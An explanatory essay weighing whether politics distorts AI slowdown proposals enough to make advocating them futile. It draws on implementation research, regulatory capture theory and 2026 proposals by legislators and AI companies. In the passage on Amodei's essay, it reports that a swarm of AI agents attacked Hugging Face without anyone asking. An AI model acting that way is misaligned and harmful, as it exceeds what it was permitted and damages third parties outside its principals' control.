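# How politics changes policy proposals, and whether that makes advocating an AI slowdown futile

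## The case that politics makes slowdown advocacy futile

An AI slowdown is any deliberate reduction in the pace at which companies develop the most capable AI systems. Campaigners and some researchers have asked for one since about 2023. In 2026 members of the US Congress and the heads of several AI companies joined them, though they did not all mean the same thing. Most versions need a government to act at some point, and governments seldom enact a proposal unchanged. Some people therefore conclude that asking for a slowdown is pointless or even harmful, and that anyone worried about AI should ask only for what can pass.

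The campaign group PauseAI asks for an international treaty under which governments would halt the training of the most powerful AI systems until developers know how to build them safely. In *Press Play To Continue*, a March 2026 essay against such proposals, Anton Leicht predicts that if the idea ever won a majority in the US Congress, it would become a national moratorium, rushed through before the presidential primaries, with a promise to settle the international part later. The law might include a pause without an export ban, or hinder the release of new models without limiting what companies develop internally.

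Distortion is any change between a proposal and its eventual effect that takes the effect away from the proposal's aim. It has three forms, which can overlap:

- Narrowing is a loss of scope, force or speed while the aim stays the same. Lawmakers add exemptions, raise thresholds, weaken penalties or postpone the starting date.
- Regulatory capture directs regulation away from the public interest and towards that of the regulated industry, through the industry's own influence.
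- Backfire occurs when a rule leaves the problem it addresses worse than no rule would have.

The moratorium Leicht imagines is narrower than the treaty, and he thinks it would also backfire, because chips, money and talent would move to countries outside democratic control. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, worry more about regulatory capture. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports their warning that case-by-case regulation of AI models could let companies continue acting dangerously with official approval.

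### The demands as of late 2026

The broadest request is for any kind of slowdown. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) included three things: slower progress overall, for example because funding falls; a shift of effort away from the work that leads most directly to danger; and a halt to some kinds of work until people can be strongly confident that they are safe. Legislation is only one of the routes she listed, which also include persuading researchers and funders to stop and getting laboratories to agree on precautions.

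A government that does act has to choose what to limit. The last option listed in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a limit on risk itself, such as less than 1% existential risk per month for each company, enforced by independent assessors. The group considers this option ideal but concedes that it needs more preparation than the cruder ones and may be hard to carry out competently.

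A pause is a slowdown that stops a defined kind of development for a set time or until a stated condition is met. PauseAI's proposed treaty would impose a pause on every country at once. Leicht thinks that an enforceable treaty is the least feasible part of the proposal and that the rest depends on it.

A conditional pause begins only when something triggers it. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a scheme in which developers stop certain activities when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, and resume only once they reach certain safety thresholds. The paper gives four versions: a voluntary one that relies on public pressure, an agreement among developers, a single auditor who tests all participants' models, and a legal duty to test and pause. In June 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, suggested a different condition.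 Its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, head of its research institute, proposed a form of coordination in which each laboratory could verify that its rivals around the world had stopped or slowed (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

A moratorium is a pause imposed by law, and it can apply to something AI needs rather than to AI training. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed one on AI data centres, the large buildings full of computers on which companies train and run their models. Their bill, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, would stop the construction and upgrading of these data centres until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation that expressly ends the moratorium. The Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version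 of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) lists safety as one of three concerns behind the bill, alongside the economic and environmental effects of AI.

A ban on superintelligence has a narrower target and no fixed end. In October 2025 the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a ban until scientists broadly agree that development can proceed safely and the public strongly supports it. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 signatures. In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar turned the demand into a bill. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. Violators would face up to 20 years in prison.

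The bill's reach depends on its definition of superintelligence, and the published wordings differ. The official summary covers systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, published on the day of the launch, gives a wording that covers systems that exceed human performance across most domains. Both wordings also cover systems with the capacity to disempower humanity. A system that lacks that capacity and only matches human performance would be banned under the summary's wording but not the other.

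Employees of the leading AI companies have asked for much less. Their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", was published on 28 July 2026 with more than 1,200 signatures. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories include Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. They want the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that becomes necessary, but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet. According to The Decoder's summary, they argue that AI research may soon be automated, that capabilities could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems, and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

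Amodei went further six weeks later. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must slow the improvement of their models now, and gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's.
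2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

He does not use "pacing" to mean halting. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. He believes that with current models, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

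In a sequel published on 30 November, he outlined legislation, including a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Casar replied that the country needs a ban. By then, a voluntary White House accord included a measure similar to Amodei's first step, and several milder bills were pending in Congress.

Other legislators have asked the companies to act. In a letter from the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to coordinate the pace of development among themselves.

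### The argument, premise by premise

Critics of slowdown advocacy rarely set out their reasoning in full. Put together, it has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Proposals change greatly before they take effect.
2. The changes run systematically against the proposals' aims.
3. A distorted slowdown is worthless, or worse than no slowdown.
4. Advocates cannot control which version arrives.

Therefore advocating a slowdown is futile or harmful.

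Premise 1 covers every stage between a draft and its results, from bargaining in the legislature through agency rulemaking to enforcement and the courts. The argument also needs premise 2, because bargaining could strengthen a proposal. Leicht gives a reason to expect bargaining to weaken a pause proposal instead. A majority for a pause would have to unite people worried about jobs, concentrated wealth, the environment and human extinction. Nearly all of those concerns have bigger lobbies and constituencies than catastrophic risk does, so the coalition would first trade away the provisions that matter most for preventing catastrophe.

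Premise 3 contains two claims. The milder one is that a distorted slowdown achieves nothing. Grace has often met this view, and she criticizes the habit of mind behind it, which is to treat a regulation as worthless unless it obstructs every dangerous project. Leicht makes the harsher claim that a distorted slowdown does damage that inaction would have avoided.

The argument needs premise 4 because otherwise an advocate could campaign for the good version and withdraw support if a bad one came up for a vote. Leicht tells safety advocates that "you don't control what comes of any of it".

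Suppose a campaign changes the probability of each possible law by Δp, and each law has a value v compared with passing no law. The campaign's effect through legislation is then the sum of Δp × v over all possible laws. Under premises 1 and 2, most of the added probability goes to distorted versions of the proposal. Under premise 3, those versions have a value of zero or less, and under premise 4, advocates can't shift the probability back to undistorted ones. The campaign is futile if the sum is zero and harmful if it is negative.

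The size of each effect matters as well as whether it is good or bad, because a small added chance of a very good law can outweigh a large added chance of a slightly bad one. A campaign can also lower the chance of passing a moderate law, and the total should include that loss. The sum excludes a campaign's other effects, such as changes in how companies behave.

Many critics then take a further step, from what to campaign for to what to say:

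5. One should publicly state only what is feasible.

Political feasibility here means whether a government would adopt and keep a policy if particular people tried to bring that about, or how likely that is. Premise 5 does not follow from the other four. Someone can accept all four and work only on a modest transparency law, yet still say in public that a worldwide pause would be better if countries could agree on one. It is also possible to reject all four and keep quiet about the ideal for fear that people will stop listening.

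People often judge a policy's feasibility and desirability in the same sentence, which makes it hard to tell whether they would want the policy if it were feasible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks him to separate the two judgements by saying whether he would favor or oppose an indefinite pause that every relevant party joined.

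### Three different charges

Calling advocacy "futile or harmful" makes two accusations that need different proof. The economist Albert Hirschman separated them in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), a study of two centuries of arguments against reform. He found three recurring objections among opponents of the French Revolution's declaration of rights, the extension of the vote and the welfare state.

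The futility thesis is that a reform will change nothing because deeper forces decide the outcome. The Italian theorists Gaetano Mosca and Vilfredo Pareto, for example, argued that a small elite would go on ruling however many people could vote. The perversity thesis is that a reform will worsen the problem it addresses. Critics of poor relief, for example, blamed it for poverty. The jeopardy thesis is that a reform may achieve its purpose but will endanger something already gained. Opponents of a wider franchise in Victorian Britain feared that it would threaten the country's established liberties.

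To show that a slowdown law is futile, a critic has to show that it makes little or no difference to the pace of AI development. To show that it is perverse, the critic needs evidence that the law sped up development. A charge of jeopardy requires evidence that the law harms some other good. When President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that he would not stifle the growth of AI, he was making a charge of jeopardy, and he could be right about growth even if a slowdown made AI much safer.

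Whether a campaign can produce a slowdown is a separate question from whether a slowdown law would work once passed, and evidence on one does little to settle the other. Three critics doubt that the campaigns will succeed. Deseret News (2026) published the view that no call to slow AI before the employees' letter had made any difference. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, guessed that the slowdown would not happen, after Trump had rejected Amodei's appeal and China's *Global Times* had attacked it as an attempt to hold China back. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, finds the issue too abstract to have any political appeal.

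A critic cannot consistently accuse the same policy of both futility and perversity, because a law that changes nothing cannot make matters worse. Hirschman traced this conflict to two opposite views of society. People who argue futility see a social order too rigid for reformers to change, while people who argue perversity see one so volatile that any attempt at change sets off a strong reaction. The phrase "worthless, or worse" in Premise 3 is therefore defensible only as a statement of alternatives, and a critic has to choose one of them for any particular version of a slowdown.

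Leicht can bring all three charges without contradicting himself because each concerns a different event. He thinks the campaign will probably fail to produce a law, and that any law it did produce would probably backfire. If the campaign fails, he expects it to leave a worse political climate for moderate safety policy, because lawmakers will find it easy to look reasonable by condemning the pause. Testing these claims would require a count of likely votes, an estimate of the law's effects abroad, and a record of what moderate lawmakers did after a pause bill appeared.

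Hirschman did not think such charges are always false, and towards the end of the book he argued that reformers have stock arguments too. They answer the jeopardy charge by claiming that the new reform and the older gains will reinforce each other. They answer the futility charge by claiming that history is already moving their way, so resistance will be futile. They also respond to conservative predictions that acting will bring disaster by predicting disaster from a failure to act. He thought both sets of arguments served to shut down discussion.

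Advocates of a slowdown use at least two of the reformers' arguments. Sanders compares AI development to a car racing towards a cliff, and the state lawmakers said coordinated pacing was probably the only mechanism that could prevent a catastrophe. Amodei promises that a coordinated slowdown would allow time for safety work without weakening the companies' commercial position or the American lead.

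## What is lost between a proposal and its effect

The first premise, that proposals change greatly before they take effect, is easy to believe about American law because so many people handle each proposal. Suppose a senator wants to bar companies from training a more powerful AI model until independent inspectors have tested their previous one. Her proposal would go through eight stages before taking effect.

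1. Drafting turns the idea into definitions. "More powerful" has to become something an inspector can measure, such as the amount of computation that goes into training. A dangerous model that falls outside the definition escapes the law.
2. The committee that receives the bill may never vote on it, which is how most bills in Congress end. If the chair does take it up, members can ask for exemptions or a later starting date in return for their support.
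3. On the Senate floor, opponents can usually prolong debate until 60 of the 100 senators vote to close it. The senator therefore has to satisfy people well beyond a bare majority, and the House has to pass the same text.
4. The president can refuse to sign. Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of each chamber, so the threat of one can win concessions while the bill is still in committee.
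5. The law leaves details to an agency, which writes rules on what the inspectors test and what counts as a pass. The agency can choose a lenient test or miss its deadline, and the regulated companies lobby it throughout.
6. Congress usually creates a program in one law and pays for it in another. An inspectorate that can't afford expert staff won't test much.
7. Enforcement depends on officials who decide which violations to pursue. A company may treat a small fine as a cost of doing business.
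8. Companies can ask a court to suspend the rules or strike them down. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, so vague drafting at the start can sink the rules at the end.

Researchers call the later stages between a proposal and its effect "implementation". *The Policy Implementation Process* (1975) dates the start of implementation from when a legislature has passed a law and committed the funds. A campaign whose bill has just been signed therefore still has about half of the stages to go.

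A veto point is any stage at which someone can stop a proposal. Anyone who can stop it can also bargain over it. A committee chair who could kill the senator's bill can offer to let it through without its criminal penalties, and the senator may well accept. Much of the narrowing of proposals happens this way. The political scientist George Tsebelis argued in 2002 that policies tend to be more stable when more actors have to agree to a change and when their views are further apart.

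That stability also protects a law once it has passed. Opponents of the senator's law would have to get a repeal through the same committees, both chambers and the president. Her own side would face the same obstacles if it wanted to update the law.

### Policy drift

A law can lose its effect without being amended if the world it governs changes. In 2004 the political scientist Jacob Hacker applied the term "policy drift" to this process in the American welfare state. He described social programs that had survived every attempt at repeal but protected people less and less, because jobs and families had changed and Congress had not adapted the programs to match. Opponents who lack the votes to repeal a program can often still block its updates, and they seldom have to defend the result in public.

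The federal minimum wage last rose in July 2009, to $7.25 an hour. By 2025 inflation had reduced its purchasing power by about a third, although the wording of the law was the same.

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) warns that detailed mandates for a new technology can freeze early assumptions into law. AI changes quickly, so those assumptions can soon be out of date. For example, a law might apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computation, the law won't cover them. If ordinary training runs grow larger, the law will cover more models every year, including some that no longer worry anyone.

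### The Oakland arithmetic

The best-known study of implementation concerns a federal jobs program in Oakland, California. In 1966 the Economic Development Administration (EDA) promised about $23 million for public works in the city, hoping to create some 3,000 jobs, chiefly for unemployed minority residents. The agency would finance an aircraft hangar and a marine terminal, and private companies would lease the facilities, expand and hire. *The EDA in Oakland* describes conditions that look ideal, with money available, local leaders in favor and little open conflict. After several years, the program had produced almost nothing.

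In *Implementation*, first published in 1973, Pressman and Wildavsky (1984) found that the program failed for reasons "of a prosaic and everyday character": many people had to agree on many small things and then keep to what they had agreed. They counted 30 points at which someone had to make a decision, and 70 separate agreements that the program needed to go ahead.

They then treated the agreements as independent events, so if each has probability *p* of succeeding, the chance that all 70 succeed is *p*⁷⁰. Even at 99% for each agreement, the program has only about an even chance of succeeding. At 95%, the chance falls below one half after just 14 agreements and to 2.8% by the 70th.

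In 1982 the political scientist Elinor Bowen replied that the same probability theory gives much more optimistic results if the calculation reflects how officials usually behave. For example, they try again after a failure. If an agreement has a 95% chance on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of failing twice is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. With two attempts, each agreement therefore has a 99.75% chance of success, and the chance of getting all 70 rises to about 84%.

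| Chance of each agreement on one attempt | All 70 succeed, one attempt each | All 70 succeed, up to two attempts each |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 49% | 99% |
| 95% | 2.8% | 84% |
| 90% | 0.06% | 49% |

Bowen described three other tactics. Officials can bundle agreements, so that people settle several matters in one negotiation. If seventy agreements are bundled into seven packages and each package has a 95% chance, all seven would succeed about 70% of the time. Officials can also start a bandwagon, in which early consent makes later consent more likely. If the first ten agreements have a 95% chance each and their success raises the chance for each of the other sixty to 99.5%, all seventy would succeed about 44% of the time. Finally, officials can reduce the policy so that it needs fewer agreements. With 30 instead of 70, again at 95% each, the chance that all succeed is about 21%, but the officials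 have given up part of the program to save the rest.

Both calculations depend heavily on the assumption that outcomes are independent. Bowen's second attempt helps a great deal if the first failed because someone was on vacation or a form was incomplete, but not if the person who refused has a lasting reason to refuse. If half of the 5% failure rate comes from opponents who will never agree, a second attempt raises the program's chance of success from 2.8% to only about 16%. Oakland, where conflict was mild, looks more like Bowen's case. A slowdown law would have determined opponents with a great deal of money at stake, so persistence alone would probably help less than it does in the calculation that gives 84%.

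The gloomy figures also depend on the assumption that missing any one of the 70 agreements makes the whole project fail. In practice, a missing agreement often delays a project or removes part of it. Oakland may be an example. After the *New York Times* reviewed the book favorably, the city's mayor, John Reading, wrote to the reviewer that the marine terminal and an industrial park had by then produced more than 5,000 jobs, about 40% of them for minority workers. His figure is hard to check, and some of the jobs might have come anyway. But if he was roughly right, the program suffered more from delay than from failure.

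A jobs program that starts late can partly make up for the delay if it later succeeds. Delay does more harm to a slowdown. If the slowdown is meant to gain time before companies build a particular kind of system, a law that takes effect after they have built it has lost most of its value.

### How often proposals survive

Oakland is a single case, and Pressman and Wildavsky wrote about it because it had gone wrong. *Public Policy Implementation Modeling* notes that scholars often cite Pressman and Wildavsky's book as the seminal work in the field. Most other early studies also described in detail how officials carried out a single decision, and most of their authors were pessimistic too.

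This creates selection bias, the error of drawing conclusions about a whole group from members chosen for an unusual feature. If scholars write about programs because they failed, their case studies will be full of failures even in a country where nine programs in ten work well. Researchers can learn from case studies how a program fails, but to find out how often programs fail, they have to collect cases without regard to how they ended.

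Two large projects have come close to doing that. The first, *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2017), checked over 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries against what governments then did. Parties in government at least partly fulfilled a clear majority of their pledges. In the United States, the president's party at least partly fulfilled over 60%. Yet in 31 of 33 countries in an international survey, more respondents disagreed than agreed that elected members try to keep their promises.

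The accepted manuscript of the same article, by Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2016), covers slightly fewer pledges (18,743) but gives more detail. The researchers counted a statement as a pledge only if it committed the party to a specific action or outcome that could be checked later, so "We will ensure that our government shows respect for families" did not qualify. When seven researchers separately judged whether governments had fulfilled 40 randomly selected pledges fully, partly or not at all, pairs of them agreed 93% of the time on average.

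Governing parties at least partly fulfilled 5,044 of 8,547 pledges, or 59%. Excluding pledges to leave things as they were, which are easy to keep, the figure is still 56%. British governments, all single-party majorities in the years covered, at least partly fulfilled 86% of theirs.

The manuscript also tests whether more veto points mean fewer kept promises, and the results are mixed. The odds that a party in a coalition government fulfilled a pledge were about a third of those for a party that governed alone with a majority. A second legislative chamber or a federal system made no significant difference. Promises were less likely to be kept under a presidential system, but the United States was the only one in the sample, so the cause could be something else about the country. Sharing executive power with another party seems to matter more than the number of formal hurdles, which is hard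 to reconcile with estimating a proposal's chances by multiplying the probabilities of clearing each step.

These numbers are encouraging, but they overstate how well proposals survive, for two reasons. A half-kept promise counts as "at least partly" fulfilled, so the successes include many policies that were narrowed. The people who made these promises also went on to hold power, and most campaigners for an AI slowdown won't. Parties that stayed in opposition saw fewer of their pledges enacted, although the share in Germany was still 45%, partly because rival parties often promise similar things.

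Parties might also protect their record of keeping promises by promising only what they expect to deliver. Thomson and colleagues doubt that parties often do this, and point out that Republican platforms regularly promised a constitutional amendment against abortion that had almost no chance of passing.

*Party Mandates and Democracy*, a later book on much the same group of countries, supports the main finding. It concludes that governments in most countries act on a majority of their pledges most of the time. More recent research on over 7,000 pledges in twelve countries finds that governing parties keep fewer promises when their economies are more exposed to global trade and finance, and that the effect is largest for left-wing parties. One reason is that companies, including AI companies, can threaten to move their business to another country when a government proposes stricter rules.

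The second project started from lobbying, which is closer to the position of a slowdown campaign. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) complained that researchers and journalists had based their picture of lobbying on captivating but atypical examples. They instead drew organizations at random from the official register of lobbying in Washington, giving the most active ones a higher chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the federal issue they had dealt with most recently. The resulting 98 issues ranged from trade with China to Medicaid payments to social workers in nursing facilities. The researchers interviewed the lobbyists between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years.

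After two years, policy had not changed on 68 of the 98 issues. After four years, it had still not changed on 58. Policy had changed modestly on 13 of the other 40 and significantly on 27. The researchers defined a significant change as one likely to have a large effect on the people concerned. In those cases, the advocates of change tended to get most or all of what they wanted.

Health professionals wanted standard insurance policies to cover infant hearing tests. In 1999 they got a modest change, 22 federal grants to states worth about $150,000 each. On trade with China, by contrast, Congress had to choose between making normal trade relations permanent and leaving things as they were, and the House passed the bill without considering any amendments.

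Baumgartner and colleagues found that significant policy changes outnumbered modest ones by two to one. If bargaining always weakened proposals, we would expect the opposite. The researchers suggest that lawmakers have too little time to reopen a policy unless they think the problem is serious, and that once they do, they see little point in a small adjustment. Delay did not seem to weaken proposals either. Between the second year and the fourth, the number of issues with significant change rose by ten, while the number with modest change stayed the same.

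These results change the first premise more than they refute it. Most proposals in Washington go nowhere, so campaigners have more reason to worry about getting no law at all after years of work than about getting a feeble one. That supports a version of the futility charge, but it weakens the fear that asking for a slowdown will probably produce a mangled one, because Leicht's hasty national moratorium would first have to be among the minority of proposals that pass.

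The sample is limited evidence for this, partly because the researchers usually began studying an issue partway through its course. On two-thirds of the issues, lobbyists had already been working for at least two years, and they may have reduced their demands before anyone interviewed them. The study also records what the government adopted, which leaves out much of the loss that can occur in funding and enforcement. It covers one country about 25 years ago.

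The president had the strongest influence on the outcome. Defenders of the existing policy had an estimated 88% chance of keeping it for two years when the administration was not pushing for change, and a 29% chance when it was. When the administration defended the existing policy, the chance of any change within two years dropped from 24% to 6%. President Trump has promised not to stifle AI, so a slowdown bill during his presidency starts from the worse position, with the administration against it.

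A political system with several veto points can also give advocates several ways to get a policy adopted. Campaigners wanted a trade bill to let African countries obtain generic AIDS drugs without paying the patent holders a license fee. Congress dropped that provision, but President Clinton then put it into effect by executive order. Such victories can be short-lived. In 1997 Clinton's Interior Department limited the land that mining companies could use for processing ore, and after 2001 President George W. Bush's appointees withdrew the limit.

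### Proposals that grew stronger

Politics strengthens some proposals. The two best-known environmental examples are as unrepresentative as Oakland, because people remember them for succeeding. They show what is needed for politics to strengthen a proposal, but not how often that happens.

The first is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers once used in refrigerators and spray cans. The United States proposed eventually cutting CFCs by 95%, while the European Community wanted little more than a cap on production. In September 1987 they initially agreed to a 50% cut by the end of the 1990s. A critic could then have cited the treaty as proof that bargaining ruins good proposals.

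Three years later in London, the member countries agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000. In Copenhagen in 1992, they brought the deadline for developed countries forward to 1996. The final version went further than the American proposal that the negotiators had cut in half.

This was possible partly because of rules the negotiators had written into the treaty. Governments had to review the limits at least every four years in light of new science. A two-thirds majority that accounted for at least half of consumption could tighten the limits on chemicals already listed, and the tighter limits bound every member without a new round of ratification. The voting rule removed most of the veto points from later decisions, and the regular reviews guarded against drift by giving members an occasion to update the rules.

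The science also became more alarming. In March 1988 a NASA-led panel of scientists reported that the ozone layer had thinned over the Northern Hemisphere as well as Antarctica. Later that month DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced that it would stop making them. DuPont was developing replacements, so a ban would create a market for its new products and hurt it less than it would hurt a company with nothing else to sell. Restrictions on trade with countries outside the treaty gave governments a reason to join. In 1990 the members added a fund to help poorer countries with the cost.

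The US Clean Air Act of 1970 grew stronger for a different reason. Public concern about pollution was rising quickly. President Nixon sent Congress a clean air bill in February, and some 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day in April. Senator Edmund Muskie, who led the Senate's work on pollution, was a likely opponent for Nixon in the 1972 presidential election. In May, a report by a group working with the consumer advocate Ralph Nader accused Muskie of being soft on polluters.

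Nixon and Muskie now each had a reason to outdo the other. Muskie's subcommittee wrote a bill that required carmakers to cut the main pollutants from new cars by 90% around the middle of the decade, several years before the administration had planned to require anything similar. The Senate passed it 73 to 0, and Nixon signed the final law on the last day of the year. The carmakers had objected that they did not have the technology, but for a few months this had little effect because no ambitious politician wanted to be the one who weakened the bill.

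The carmakers had more success later, when regulators and Congress postponed the deadlines several times, including in the 1977 amendments. The full cuts in hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide arrived five or six years late, though the law still made new cars far cleaner. The law was strong because politicians had competed for votes, so its opponents could win delays once public attention faded. The Montreal Protocol depended less on a moment of public attention because its members had already agreed on how to tighten it.

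A slowdown law could borrow that part of the Protocol by requiring regular reviews and letting a regulator tighten the limits when tests show new dangers. A weak first version would then be less of a defeat. It would be harder to put AI companies in DuPont's position. A chemical company could stop making CFCs and sell its customers another refrigerant, but a company that sells the most capable AI has no obvious substitute to offer if a law stops it from building the next model.

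## Regulatory capture and how to tell when it has happened

Premise 2 claims that changes to a proposal run systematically against its aim. A common explanation is that regulated companies press for weaker rules year after year, while the public loses interest. The carmakers who won delays to the Clean Air Act fit this explanation. If this usually ended in regulatory capture, a slowdown law would probably come to serve the AI companies it was meant to restrain.

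### How an industry gets its way

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why a small group can defeat a large one that has more at stake in total. Suppose a safety rule would cost five AI companies $1 billion a year between them and bring 300 million people $3 billion in benefits. Each company stands to lose $200 million, so it would gladly spend $20 million on lobbyists. Each citizen stands to gain $10, which is too little to justify an afternoon reading the bill. Citizens also have a reason to leave the work to others, because they would get the $10 either way. The five companies can agree to share the cost of a campaign, and they will notice if one of them doesn't pay.

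In 1971 the economist George Stigler added that industries often want regulation. A government can keep out new competitors, prop up prices and hold back substitutes, and politicians will do this in return for votes and money. One of his examples was the federal board that regulated airlines, which had not let in any new major carrier since Congress created the board in 1938. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) builds on Stigler's conclusion that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and "designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

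Five years later Sam Peltzman, another economist, corrected the theory. Politicians need support from voters as well as from industry, so they balance the two. Let a politician's support be S(p, π), where p is the price consumers pay and π is the industry's profit. Support falls as p rises and increases with π. The politician will let the price rise until the support gained from higher profits equals the support lost among consumers:

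(∂S/∂π) × (dπ/dp) = −∂S/∂p

Profit peaks at the price a monopolist would choose, so dπ/dp is zero there. A small cut from that price barely reduces the industry's profit but still pleases voters. The politician will therefore always set the price below the monopoly level, and the industry will get only part of what it wants. In Peltzman's version, an industry can also lose. In 1978 Congress began to dismantle the protections Stigler had described, although most of the large airlines objected.

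If we replace price with danger to the public, the model predicts AI rules weaker than voters want and stricter than the companies want. It also predicts that the rules will tighten as more voters pay attention.

Capture can happen without a bargain of this kind or a bribe. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) describes how it can grow out of routine contact between officials and companies in a technical field, where officials find it hard not to defer to people who know more. Dickinson notes that an agency may lack technical staff, and that even expert staff may not know how companies adjust systems already in use or weigh one risk against another. Officials then ask the companies, which tend to recommend their own practices as the standard for everyone.

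Officials can also come to share an industry's outlook because they move in the same circles or admire its leaders. The legal scholar James Kwak called this cultural capture in his work on financial regulation. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues spoke to an AI researcher who had seen company executives use their status to dismiss outside experts as out of date and to claim that the people who actually build AI aren't worried about it.

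### A demanding test

Almost any weak rule suits the industry it covers, so capture is easy to allege. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss complained that scholars too often inferred it from the outcome alone. They proposed that anyone who claims capture should show three things:

1. what the public interest required, stated clearly enough for others to dispute it;
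2. that policy shifted away from the public interest and towards the industry's;
3. that the industry intended this shift and took action that could plausibly have caused it.

Regulatory capture can be strong or weak. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation at all. Under weak capture, the industry reduces the benefits of a rule, but the rule still does more good than harm. Someone who wants to show that a slowdown law would be worthless has to predict strong capture, which takes more evidence than predicting that companies will influence the law.

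The open-source exemption in the European Union's AI Act shows how hard the test is to pass. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can run or alter the models. The Act exempts these developers from some documentation requirements unless their models pose what it calls systemic risk. Two of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who joined the French AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would exempt the company.

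His lobbying is good evidence of intent and action, but it is less clear that it caused the exemption, since the French government had its own reasons to protect a promising national company. The public interest is also in dispute. Open models let outsiders inspect the technology and small companies build on it, but they also let users strip out the safeguards. Ball wants more oversight of the leading AI developers, yet he judged in 2025 that the benefits of the most advanced open models probably outweighed the added risks at that time. A legislator could have reached the same view without hearing from Mistral.

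The known facts about Mistral therefore establish an attempt at capture. To show that the attempt succeeded, a critic would need more evidence, such as records of officials dropping their own risk assessment after meeting the company, or an amendment that copied the company's draft.

### Protective rules and missing rules

Stigler's airlines benefited from rules that kept competitors out. Carpenter used the term "corrosive capture" for the opposite case, in which an industry gets rules weakened or removed. Companies seeking protection from competitors would campaign for a slowdown law that hurt their rivals more than themselves, while those seeking weaker rules would campaign against any slowdown law.

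Many opponents of AI regulation predict protective capture. They say safety rules serve the large laboratories, which can afford lawyers and compliance staff that start-ups cannot. Dickinson's main example is California's 2018 privacy law. A wealthy property developer had paid for a ballot initiative on privacy, and legislators rushed a law through to head it off, relying partly on language from lobbyists and industry insiders. Companies softened a rule that the threat of a popular vote had forced on them, so the case is at least as good an example of corrosive capture.

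Europe's general privacy law, which took effect in 2018, is better evidence that rules can hurt small companies. Rebecca Janssen and three other economists estimated in 2022 that the law drove about a third of the apps out of Google's app store and halved the rate at which new ones appeared. But large American technology companies had lobbied hard to weaken the law. If the law strengthened their position, they had not intended it to, so it does not meet the Carpenter–Moss test for capture.

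Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed were more afraid of weak AI rules, or none, than of rules that shut out competitors. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. One of them thought the idea of a regulatory barrier made little sense because a single training run can cost a billion dollars, which already keeps most newcomers out. Ball also finds that technology companies have seldom lobbied for such protection in recent decades.

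A slowdown could still protect the leading companies, because a law that froze every company's progress at the same moment would keep whoever was ahead in the lead. Moral campaigners and companies that stand to profit sometimes back the same rule, and a company can sincerely want a safety rule that also helps it. The test for capture is how the law treats newcomers. A limit that applies only to the largest training runs does little to a start-up, while a license that every developer needs could put it out of business.

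Accusations of capture can also serve the accuser's interests. Wei and colleagues question whether some of them are sincere, including statements by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. They also cite a 2021 study of how talk of captured regulators helped make deregulation look legitimate in Boston's taxi trade.

### What researchers have found in AI policy

Wei and colleagues carried out 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, think-tank experts and others. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They showed the interviewees a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

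| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting (steering which problems and solutions officials consider) | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Withholding or selectively releasing information | 9 |
| Status of executives and technical experts | 7 |
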